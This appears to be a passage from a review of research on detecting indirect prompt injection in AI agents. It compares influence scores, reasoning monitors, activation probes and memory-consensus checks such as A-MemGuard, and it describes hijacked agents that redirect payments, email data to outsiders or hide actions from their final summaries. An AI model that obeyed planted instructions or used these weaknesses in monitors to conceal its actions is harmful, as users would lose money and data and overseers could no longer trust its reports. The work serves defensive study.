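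Suppose the agent would make a certain payment with probability 0.8 given the full input, 0.4 without the request and 0.02 without the invoice. The request scores log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.7, and the invoice scores log(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7, so CausalArmor flags the invoice. But an honest invoice could easily produce these numbers, because without it the agent would have to guess the account number.

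When CausalArmor flags a piece of text, a language model removes the instructions from it, the system deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses its action again. Deleting the reasoning helps because an agent that has already written "I must complete this transfer first" may continue with the transfer even after the instruction is gone. When the reasoning was kept, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

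The scores come from a smaller model, usually Gemma-3-12B, which estimates how likely each action is given the agent's input. This keeps the test's compute needs low and lets it work with commercial agents whose probabilities are hidden. The table gives Kim and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with a standard attack, in percent.

| Agent's model | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | Harmless tasks completed: CausalArmor | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CausalArmor |
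|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.61 | 56.26 | 32.47 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.44 | 82.47 | 2.32 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.78 | 86.60 | 5.06 | 0.11 |

Harmless runs took 22% to 30% longer. Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, a test in which another language model adapts its planted text to the conversation between the user and the agent. CausalArmor reduced attack success there from 88.87% to 3.65% with Gemini 3 Pro, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%.

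These figures measure the whole defence, including the model that cleans the flagged text. If that model reliably removes planted instructions and leaves everything else alone, the defence can perform well even if its scores often flag harmless text. The scores may also be low for both of two tool results that contain the same planted instruction, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence across several pieces of text, but found that in attacks on AgentDojo one piece was usually decisive.

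*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also looks for influential text, but it uses a model's attention weights instead of running the agent again. These weights indicate how strongly each word of the action draws on each word of the input. The system selects the passages with the highest average attention and gives them to a monitoring model, along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Under one rule, instructions necessary for the user's task are not attacks. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 22% to 1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%.

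### When only the source of a value changes

Ordinary benchmarks can't show what an influence score responds to, because an attacked run differs from a harmless one in three ways at once: the outside text, the action, and whether the user permitted that action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separated these factors with 24 matched cases, six each for payments, emails, calendar invitations and adding people to Slack.

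In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to send money to Alice. In the first version, the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the second, the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The number, the payment and the user's permission are the same in both. In the third version, the agent sends the money to Mallory, which the user never authorised.

Ahad and colleagues scored these actions with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's test, because the original code wasn't available. The score is the user's request's support for the action minus the outside text's support for it, so a lower score makes the action look more like an attack. They calculated the scores with two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

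Moving the value from the request to the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. The score fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Almost all the change came from the moved value. Support from the request fell and support from the tool rose, as expected of a measure of influence.

The score also responded to real violations. The unauthorised action scored lower than the authorised one that used the tool, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change of source moved the score about twice as far. It had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama and in 14 with Gemma.

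Choosing a better threshold helped only a little. At the highest threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions, the test caught 25.0% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. These figures are optimistic because Ahad and colleagues found the thresholds by looking at the same cases. Finding no false alarms in only 24 independent cases is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

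They also tested AgentWatcher and AttriGuard on matched actions. For AgentWatcher, they varied whether the outside text agreed with the user's request or contradicted it. The table shows how often each check flagged or blocked authorised and unauthorised actions. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for these cases, which is the rate for unauthorised actions divided by the rate for authorised ones.

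| Check | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor's score with Llama, default threshold | 62.5% | 75.0% | 1.2 |
| CausalArmor's score with Gemma, default threshold | 72.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 16.7% | 87.5% | 5.3 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text contradicts the user | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
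| AttriGuard | 47.1% | 36.3% | 0.8 |

AgentWatcher distinguished the actions fairly well until the outside text contradicted the user. It then flagged everything, including agents that were still doing what the user wanted. This is reasonable for detecting whether an agent was exposed to a conflicting instruction, but useless for telling whether the agent obeyed it.

AttriGuard blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones, by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 36.3 points more often to 14.6 points less often). The interval includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance, but the experiment gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones.

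The reason is that AttriGuard doesn't review calls that exactly match a call in the second run. Its judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls matched and went ahead without review, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. The second run reads a rewritten version of the attacker's text, so it can make the attacker's call too, and the original call then skips review. Ahad and colleagues say they haven't shown that the conflicting text caused these matches.

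These cases are harder than most. Ahad and colleagues built them so that the source of a value could change while everything else stayed the same, and for the scoring test they specified the unauthorised action themselves instead of waiting for an agent to choose it. The ratios in the table therefore don't predict how well the defences would work in everyday use. But there is some evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary tasks. In 29 privileged decisions from harmless benchmark runs, the user's request had more influence than outside text in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

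The reconstructed CausalArmor also activated in 18 of 26 harmless decisions. If that rate were typical, an activation would be at most 1.4 times as likely in a hijacked decision as in a harmless one. Each false alarm added only about 2.4 seconds to clean the text, which may be why an agent using CausalArmor can still complete most harmless tasks even if the score is a weak sign of hijacking.

### What happens after a block

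The results for AttriGuard look very different when the agent can continue. Ahad and colleagues ran the agent on 14 ordinary tasks, with and without AttriGuard and with three kinds of outside text, repeating each combination five times for a total of 420 runs. When the outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The confidence interval for this reduction is wide, at 4.3 to 42.9 percentage points, but excludes zero.

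This is consistent with the matched test, which measured whether AttriGuard would block a given call. In the live runs, a block returned a warning, and the agent could then do something else. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls in the runs with contradictory text, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. So a defence can reduce harm even if each block is weak evidence of a hijack, because it gives the agent another chance to follow the request.

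AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised actions in the same runs, and each time the agent failed to achieve the authorised result. Overall, the user got the authorised result in 54.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 67.1% with it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When there was no contradictory text, the authorised result was somewhat less common with AttriGuard than without it.

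Ahad and colleagues also found a flaw in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After it had returned only empty results, the next group of tool calls could run unchecked. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which carried out the unauthorised action. The flaw probably accounts for both unauthorised outcomes that remained with the defence on. A small change to the code restored the checks.

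The live runs also show a problem with judging a defence by whether the agent completes its tasks. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as successful although the agent had not produced the result the user authorised. In a separate experiment, Ahad and colleagues had three models choose again at a single privileged decision and then replayed the rest of the original run. In 23 of 78 cases, the task passed even though the immediate action had the wrong effect, and in 22 of those the model had used the right tool. An experimenter who records only tool names and final success would miss errors like the wrong account in outcome B.

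### Who may set the account number

Outcome B shows why influence and permission differ. An honest invoice must influence the payment, because the agent takes the account number from it. If a fraudster replaces the digits, the invoice still influences the payment in the same way and just as much. A measure of influence will therefore give both payments about the same score, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and moving the threshold can't help.

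*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that choose an option from a catalogue. The user's request doesn't name any of the options, so the catalogue outweighs the request in every decision, honest or not. An attacker can also plant a false claim that leads the agent to choose one permitted option over another. AttriGuard's developers accept that a web page may determine such a choice, for example when the user asks the agent to email Alice if a page is in English and Bob otherwise. Their test checks for text that steers the agent beyond what the user allowed, so it can miss a false claim that only changes which permitted option the agent chooses.

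Whether a piece of text may determine an action depends on who wrote it and what the user left that person to decide. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for building realistic attack tests. A company that sends a bill may decide the amount, so a changed amount on its own bill is not prompt injection. An unrelated email that changes the amount the agent pays is an attack, even if the resulting payment is the same, because the email's sender has no say in the amount. By the same reasoning, Alder may state its own account number, but someone who tampers with Alder's invoice may not change it.

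This rule is harder to apply to a running agent than to a benchmark, where the experimenter knows who wrote each piece of text. Influence scores could still help, because they can identify the invoice as the source of the account number. The scaffold can then check whether that source is allowed to set the number and whether the number matches a record the attacker could not have changed, such as the bank's own record of February's payment.

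## Studies of what hijacked agents write and what their activations show

A plan made in advance and a second run both require extra calls to a model. An agent's reasoning, its final message to the user and its activations (the numbers its model computes while processing text) already exist in every run, so a check that used them could require little extra computation. But the agent normally produces all three after reading the planted text, which may have influenced any of them. Hijacked agents sometimes contradict themselves, but their reasoning can also support the attacker's action.

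### When an agent decides to comply

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when agents decide to follow planted instructions. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent first reads the planted text, then let the agent finish each run several times, usually eight with its reasoning switched off and four with it on. Continuations of the same run share the same history, so any difference in their outcomes arises after the agent has read the text.

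They then calculated how much of the variation in outcomes is already settled at that point:

V = Var[p(s)] / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)],

where p(s) is the probability that the agent complies from starting point s, and ȳ is the overall share of branches in which it complies. If the agent always complies from half the starting points and never from the other half, V is 1. If it complies half the time from every starting point, V is 0.

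For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. With reasoning on, more than a third of the variation therefore arose while the agent was reasoning or later. Reasoning also reduced the share of branches in which Qwen3-8B complied from 42% to 32%, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it raised the share from 62% to 80%.

V also varied with the wording of the attack. The standard attack in these tests poses as a message from the user, so the agent has two apparently legitimate requests to weigh. On the banking tasks with reasoning on, V was 0.66 with that attack and 0.88 with one that openly tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, which probably gives the agent less to weigh.

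Jia and colleagues tested how the decision develops by taking starting points whose branches had ended differently, cutting the reasoning off partway and letting the agent continue four times from each cut. On the banking tasks, the share of the variation in outcomes that was already settled rose from 66% when the agent read the text to 78% after 30% of its reasoning, 84% at the halfway point and 87% at 70%, so the decision seems to form gradually. Keeping the early reasoning also made the original outcome more likely to recur, so the reasoning probably helps determine the action rather than only justifying it afterwards.

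### Reasoning that supports the attack

In the banking runs from these mixed starting points, most of the agents that complied discussed the planted instruction early in their reasoning. One agent mistook it for a note from the user, wavered between the two tasks, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account.

A check that compares reasoning with action would probably miss such a hijack. In outcome A of the Alder example, the agent might write that the invoice includes an urgent note from the user, who wants the contact list sent first, and then send the list. The action follows from the reasoning, so the check flags nothing. The agent's mistake is believing that the user wrote the note, and detecting it requires checking the user's actual request.

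Jia and colleagues did not count how often the reasoning in complying runs supported the final call, so their experiment gives no detection rate for this check. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the model's moves mostly followed the end of its reasoning. This suggests that reasoning commonly supports the final action, but a toy problem is weak evidence about agents that send emails and payments.

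Discussing the planted instruction is also only a weak sign that an agent has complied with it. Nearly half of the agents that resisted the instruction discussed it too, so among exposed runs, the likelihood ratio that discussion provides for compliance is at most slightly above 2.

Sometimes the early reasoning shows no trace of the attack. In one run, the planted text asked for a password change. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the planted text nor a password, and had concluded only that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. That run and all four continuations from the halfway point changed the password. The second half of the reasoning may have mentioned the planted text or the password, so this case doesn't show that the complete reasoning contradicted the call.

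Alternatively, another language model can read the reasoning and predict whether the agent will comply. The table gives the AUROC of several monitors that did this for Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks. The AUROC compares only branches from the same starting point, so a monitor can't raise its score just by recognising that a situation is dangerous in general.

| Monitor | After 30% of the reasoning | After 50% | After 70% |
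|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated best possible prediction | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, reading the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5, reading the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, reading tool calls from four simulated continuations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o was no better than guessing at first, although the reasoning already contained useful evidence. The stronger models recovered much more of it. However, the experimenters told all the monitors that read the reasoning what the planted instruction was, an advantage that a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have.

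The monitor in the last row did best without that help. It read the user's request, the tool result with the planted text, and the calls that the agent made when it continued from the cut. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the calls that the agent actually made, their AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. This suggests that a hijack is easier to recognise by comparing the agent's actions with the request than by reading its reasoning, at least for AgentDojo's attacks. But simulating the future requires several extra runs of the agent and, if these last for more than one step, a copy of the environment in which the calls have no real effect.

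Any check on reasoning also requires readable reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

### Safe reasoning followed by an unsafe call

Some hijacked agents do contradict their own reasoning. In one of the branching runs, SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task, but its next call transferred money to the attacker.

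Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a similar pattern while testing a defence. When their detector finds signs of planted text, the defence inserts a statement at the start of the agent's reasoning that it has just read untrusted content and must not carry out any task from that content. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, the defence reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

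They then examined the attacks that still succeeded. In 108 of 4,260 defended runs (852 cases at each of five detector settings), the attack succeeded even though the defence had inserted its opening. In a recurring pattern, the agent correctly explained why it should ignore the planted task, but its next tool call did not follow that reasoning.

In one example, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. In its reasoning, the agent compared four restaurants, chose one and promised to provide the details. It then emailed an outside address with the subject "All messages with Travel Agency" and its restaurant notes as the body. Checking the action against the reasoning should catch this, since nothing in the reasoning calls for an email, and checking it against a plan made in advance should too.

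The 108 failures are 2.5% of the runs, but this isn't the rate at which hijacked agents contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues don't report how many of the 108 fit the pattern, and all five settings use the same 852 cases, so some failures may be repeats. More importantly, the defence wrote the start of the safety reasoning. Without that opening, the agent might have justified the attacker's action, which would have removed the contradiction.

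This artificial contradiction could still be useful. If an operator makes every agent begin by stating that it will ignore outside instructions, a hijacked agent has to act against that statement to carry out the attack, and a program or another model could look for the contradiction. This check would need testing on harmless runs, especially on tasks where the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

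Some evidence also comes from agents without the inserted opening. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had just read planted text. They showed GPT-5.4 only the reasoning and action from each step.

| What the judge found | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| The reasoning didn't consider the risk | 30.9% |
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but the agent didn't respond effectively | 47.0% |
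| The agent explicitly rejected the planted task and acted safely | 22.1% |

The middle row gives an upper limit on self-contradiction at these steps, because it includes steps at which the agent merely failed to defend itself and steps that only prepared the way for the attack.

The attack ultimately failed in 92.9% of cases in the third category. But only 47.8% of the steps from failed attacks were in that category, so agents often escape an attack without explaining that they have noticed it. If both figures count steps, an alarm at every step outside the category would catch about 97% of the steps from successful attacks and flag 52% of those from failed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

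### The final message and the log

As in outcome C, a hijacked agent's final message can also conflict with its log, which records its tool calls and their results. The log is a better check on the message than the agent's reasoning is, because the scaffold writes the log and planted text can't easily remove a call from it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested whether attackers could hide their actions from users. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Entrants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final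 message concealed both the attack and the action. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the language model.

The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. The attack success rate varied from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the 13 models resisted every attack. These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use, because the entrants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information.

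Attackers also had to make the agent write a final message that passed the second test. For the models with published figures, about 24% to 53% of the harmful actions came with such a message. So even attackers who were trying to hide an action often failed, although some messages may have failed on another criterion, such as whether they misled the user about what the agent had done.

Successful concealment can create an inconsistency. In one scenario, a marketing email tells an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary to the user, but the log contains the call that marked the message as read. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A program could check only the calls that change or send something, and list those that the agent's final message doesn't mention.

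The competition contained only attacks, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate for this check. Uncompromised agents also leave things out. A useful summary of an hour of coding won't list every file the agent changed. The check would probably work better for payments and emails, which an agent can reasonably report one by one.

An attacker can also avoid the omission by making the harmful action sound like part of the task. In outcome B, the agent reports that it has paid Alder's invoice, and the log contains a payment of the right amount.

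### Reading activations

Activations might reveal something that the agent doesn't write down. Each layer of a language model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of these numbers,

z = w·h + b,

and raises an alarm if z is above a threshold. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, such as texts with and without planted instructions. The model computes h anyway, so a probe costs very little to run.

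In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues used this method to detect task drift, in a tool called TaskTracker. They recorded the activations when the model had only the user's request, and again after it had also read the outside text. The probe examined the difference:

Δ = h(request and outside text) − h(request).

The first set of activations is a clean reference because the model hasn't yet read the outside text. The probe was trained on ordinary extra instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested on malicious ones, where it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models. It could also distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a passage that raised the same question and answered it.

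However, TaskTracker detects only that a model has been exposed to a planted task. In a related analysis, the distance between the two sets of activations was about the same whether the model had carried out the task or ignored it. The tests also used single requests about documents rather than agents working through several steps.

Dong and colleagues extended the method to agents. They trained probes on the activations just before the agent begins its next step to detect whether the latest tool result contains planted text. On tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from the training data, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. For two of the models, the probes also detected attacks that an automated search had refined until they hijacked the agent, although the search wasn't designed to evade the probes.

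In another test, Qwen3-8B read runs that other models had produced, and its probe detected the planted text about as well as those models' own probes. This could help operators whose agent runs on a commercial model with activations they can't see. It also suggests that the signal mostly concerns the text, since Qwen3-8B had no access to the attacked model's internal state.

### What the probes learn

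Like the text detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained, a probe may reach a high AUROC by learning incidental differences between attacked and harmless examples. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) demonstrated this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* with an agent that reads web pages as screenshots. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 in distinguishing ordinary screenshots from ones with a malicious banner.

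They then replaced the words on the banner with gibberish, keeping its length, font and position. The probe distinguished these screenshots from ordinary ones as well as it had distinguished the malicious ones. Its AUROC for telling malicious banners from gibberish was 0.489, about the same as guessing. For telling malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions, it was 0.718, so the probe may have responded partly to meaning. The test included only 20 runs and one model, so both figures are very uncertain.

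For attacks in text, Li and colleagues found that four simple numbers, including the length of the prompt, perfectly separated attacks from clean examples. One of the four was the increase in length over the clean version of the same prompt. That number alone separates the groups, because it is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. A monitor in use wouldn't have a clean version for comparison.

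Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used a fairer baseline on six models. It used seven numbers that a monitor could measure, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. On the usual kind of test, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 and the probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. The test could therefore hardly distinguish a probe that recognised attacks from one that had learned when attacks tend to occur.

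Probes can learn this shortcut from the usual training data because its harmless examples come from other moments in attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath added matched harmless examples. Some came from the same moment of the same task without planted text, and others contained a harmless notice formatted like an attack. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold, in applications included in their training data.

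| Harmless case | Usual probe | Probe with matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment without planted text | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The two probes also used different training methods. When Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data, false alarms on conversations without planted text fell from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. The usual probe flagged 98% of attacks written as plain text, and the improved one flagged 96%. The usual probe was about 1.2 times as likely to raise an alarm with planted text as at the same moment without it. For the improved probe, this likelihood ratio was about 5.6.

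This success may be partly because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account throughout an application, and a probe could learn to recognise that account. In applications that were new to it, the improved probe flagged only 6% of conversations without planted text, but its detection of plain-text attacks fell to 58%.

Kale and Vishwanath intend such a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious tool results to a slower check. They estimate that if 1% of tool results contain an attack, the usual probe at the default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million results to the slower check, and the improved probe about 74,000. Only 10,000 of the million would contain attacks, so at most about 3% of the usual probe's alarms and 14% of the improved probe's would be correct. Even a correct alarm would show only that the agent had been exposed to an attack, not that it had been hijacked.

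A simple classifier that used only the words of the latest tool result also improved with the matched examples. It distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from the same moments without attacks at least as well as the improved probe did. It was worse than the probe at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold didn't carry over well to new applications. Probes may therefore have practical advantages, but much of what they detect is also available in the text.

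### From exposure to action

Even a signal that really distinguishes instructions from data may not determine what the agent does. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable Before Actionable* by varying a text's role separately from its appearance. For example, the sentence "Calculate 24 plus 76" could be a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. Probes on two models identified the role with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the link between role and quotation marks was reversed from training. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

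They then tried to change the model's behaviour through the same signal. They used 100 pairs of prompts, in which one called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. In each pair, they took the component of the activations that distinguishes instructions from data and copied it from one prompt to the other. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although the signal was readable there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of the pairs.

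The edit didn't work well on realistic attacks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using the direction learned from these simple prompts left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. Yu and colleagues reduced the rate to 21.2% only by using a direction learned from comparing hijacked and resisting runs on the Slack tasks themselves. Directions learned from one kind of source generally had little effect on attacks from another.

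Detecting compromise from activations therefore seems harder than detecting exposure. At the best layer, the direction from the simple prompts separated 96 hijacked runs from 96 that resisted, with an AUROC of 0.835. Dong and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, and these had AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.891, compared with up to 0.976 for exposure. The branching experiment suggests one reason. If an agent makes part of its decision while reasoning, activations recorded before the reasoning can't contain all the information needed to predict that decision.

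If the scores of hijacked and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 that flags 1% of harmless cases would catch about 19% of hijacked ones. If attackers hijacked 1 case in 1,000, only about 2% of the cases the probe flagged would be hijacked.

A probe for exposure may be more useful for deciding when to carefully compare the agent's next action with the user's request. It would probably not help in outcome B if the fraudster only replaced the digits on the invoice, because there would be no planted instruction to detect.

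## Experiments that compare memories, or agents, with one another

In outcome D of the Alder example, April's plan and payment agree because both rely on the false account number in the agent's memory. But the agent may have other memories, and it can compare them all with one another. A group of agents can compare its members in the same way. The majority then serves as the reference. An attacker may have written part of that reference, so the method depends on that part staying small.

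### How A-MemGuard finds the odd memory out

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, built a check of this kind for agents that look up past experiences before they act. They argue that inspecting memories one at a time is unreliable because a planted entry may look harmless until it meets the right request. A stored rule to deal with urgent-looking emails first is sensible in most offices, but it helps an attacker whose phishing message looks urgent. A-MemGuard therefore examines what each memory would lead the agent to do:

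1. The agent retrieves the memories most similar to the user's request, four by default.
2. For each memory separately, a language model works out what it implies for the request and reduces the reasoning to a chain of facts, such as "Alder Ltd, has account, 111".
3. A language model reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. It compares each chain with the consensus plan, and A-MemGuard sets aside the memories whose chains don't fit.
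5. A-MemGuard stores each rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before acting.

In symbols, the memories that remain are

M_val = {mᵢ ∈ M_r : S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ},

where M_r is the set of retrieved memories, ρᵢ is the chain that memory mᵢ produces, P is the set of all the chains, S measures how far a chain departs from the others, and τ is the threshold. In the main version, the language model's yes-or-no verdict replaces S and τ.

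Wei and colleagues also tried ways to measure the departure that take less computation. When they turned the chains into vectors and measured each one's distance from the average, the planted memories still reached the agent every time, and at least 72% of attacks succeeded. A clustering method could keep every planted memory out, but only at settings where the agent answered about 40% of harmless questions correctly.

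The main test of A-MemGuard used AgentPoison, the attack that needs to poison only a tiny fraction of a memory, against an agent that answers questions about health records. Without a defence, the planted memory reached the agent in every case, and every attack succeeded. The table gives the results with A-MemGuard, in percent, for two language models and two retrieval methods.

| Model and retrieval method | Planted memory reached the agent | Attack success rate | Harmless accuracy without A-MemGuard | Harmless accuracy with A-MemGuard |
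|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 2.13 | 36.17 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 2.12 | 36.17 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 2.13 | 12.77 | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 0.00 | 6.38 | 48.9 | 39.2 |

The paper claims that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That fits the first column of results, but the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell by between 64% and 94%. Oddly, more than a third of attacks could succeed even when the planted memory almost never got through. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's goal. Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from only 47 cases, so the differences between rows are uncertain. A-MemGuard helped less on general-knowledge questions. With Llama and DPR, for example, attack success fell only from 48% to 43%.

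Two further experiments support the idea of outvoting an attacker. When Wei and colleagues varied the number of retrieved memories, the attack success rate was 42% with two memories, 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight, while accuracy on harmless questions rose from 47% to 66%. In the second experiment, removing the lessons raised attack success only from 36% to 41%, but removing the consensus check as well raised it to 71%. The consensus check therefore provided most of the security. The lessons mattered more for accuracy, which fell from 64% to 38% without them.

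Wei and colleagues base their explanation on an analysis of recorded interactions in 17 areas of use. They extracted the relations between people, objects and actions from harmless and malicious records, and found that on average less than 1% of the relations appeared in both. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because relations that involve particular names and products seldom recur in any two sets of records. The overlap between two harmless sets might therefore be low too, and a consensus check works only if harmless memories agree with one another as well as differ from malicious ones.

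### Later tests

*MAFIA* (2026) reports a test of the original code for the consensus check, which flagged 72–81% of the planted memories that the agent retrieved but also 41–48% of the harmless ones. Planted memories were therefore only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to be flagged as harmless ones. Some of the false positives may have occurred because planted memories made up much of what the agent retrieved, which would make the harmless ones look unusual. If so, the false positive rate would be lower when no memories had been planted.

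Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, compared their own system with the full A-MemGuard, including both the consensus check and the lessons. They used AgentPoison on two sets of health records and on general-knowledge questions. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Task | GPT-5.4-mini: no defence | GPT-5.4-mini: A-MemGuard | Claude Haiku 4.5: no defence | Claude Haiku 4.5: A-MemGuard |
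|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (eICU) | 100.00 | 65.24 | 62.50 | 11.76 |
| Health records (MIMIC-III) | 100.00 | 12.12 | 37.50 | 3.60 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 60.00 | 7.00 | 80.00 | 62.00 |

The check worked well in four of the six cases, but the task it failed on varied by model. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) also found that results depended strongly on the model. A-MemGuard stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra, but under a fifth of those against GPT-4o-mini. This is unsurprising, since a language model writes the chains, the consensus and the verdicts.

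Liu and colleagues' own system, DREAM, reduced attack success with GPT-5.4-mini to 2.14% on eICU and to zero on the other two tasks. It adds a little random noise to each memory's vector and measures how well the memory keeps its place among the others. DREAM treats memories that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average as suspicious and gradually reduces their weight in later searches. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of memories will fall below that line even when nobody has planted anything. DREAM can restore a memory's weight if the memory later proves useful, which may be why the agent's accuracy did not suffer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the test worked could try to write entries that stay stable under noise.

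Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested an adaptation of A-MemGuard. In their benchmark, an agent condenses its experiences into a policy of at most 120 words and then uses it to make decisions. An attacker interferes with one part of this process. Pan and colleagues count only questions that the agent answers properly both without any memory and with a clean one, so that they don't mistake a lack of skill for a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percent.

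| What the attacker changes | No defence | Adapted A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The stored policy itself | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Some experiences, replaced with forged ones | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| The range of situations that true experiences come from | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| Which true experiences the agent keeps | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| The order in which the agent processes its experiences | 56.8 | 21.4 |
| Average | 58.8 | 50.6 |

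Nearly all of the improvement was against attacks on the order of experiences. The adapted check caused errors on only 2.4% of the clean questions, but it helped little against forged or badly chosen memories. MemForm differs a good deal from the setting Wei and colleagues designed A-MemGuard for, because the agent makes its decisions with one short policy instead of several separate memories.

### A majority vote with a guarantee

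In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a baseline named after A-MemGuard let through 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for the defence that the paper proposes. However, this baseline compares the answers that the model gives with and without its memories, rather than comparing the memories with one another. If the answers differ, it returns the one given without memories.

The test used 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. The memory held 20 true entries and one false one, and each defence went through 450 trials. A language model can't know an invented company's policies, so its answer without memories will always differ from both the attacker's answer and the right one. The baseline would probably discard true memories as often as false ones here, which would defeat the purpose of having a memory. Sharma gives no results for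 the baseline on harmless questions.

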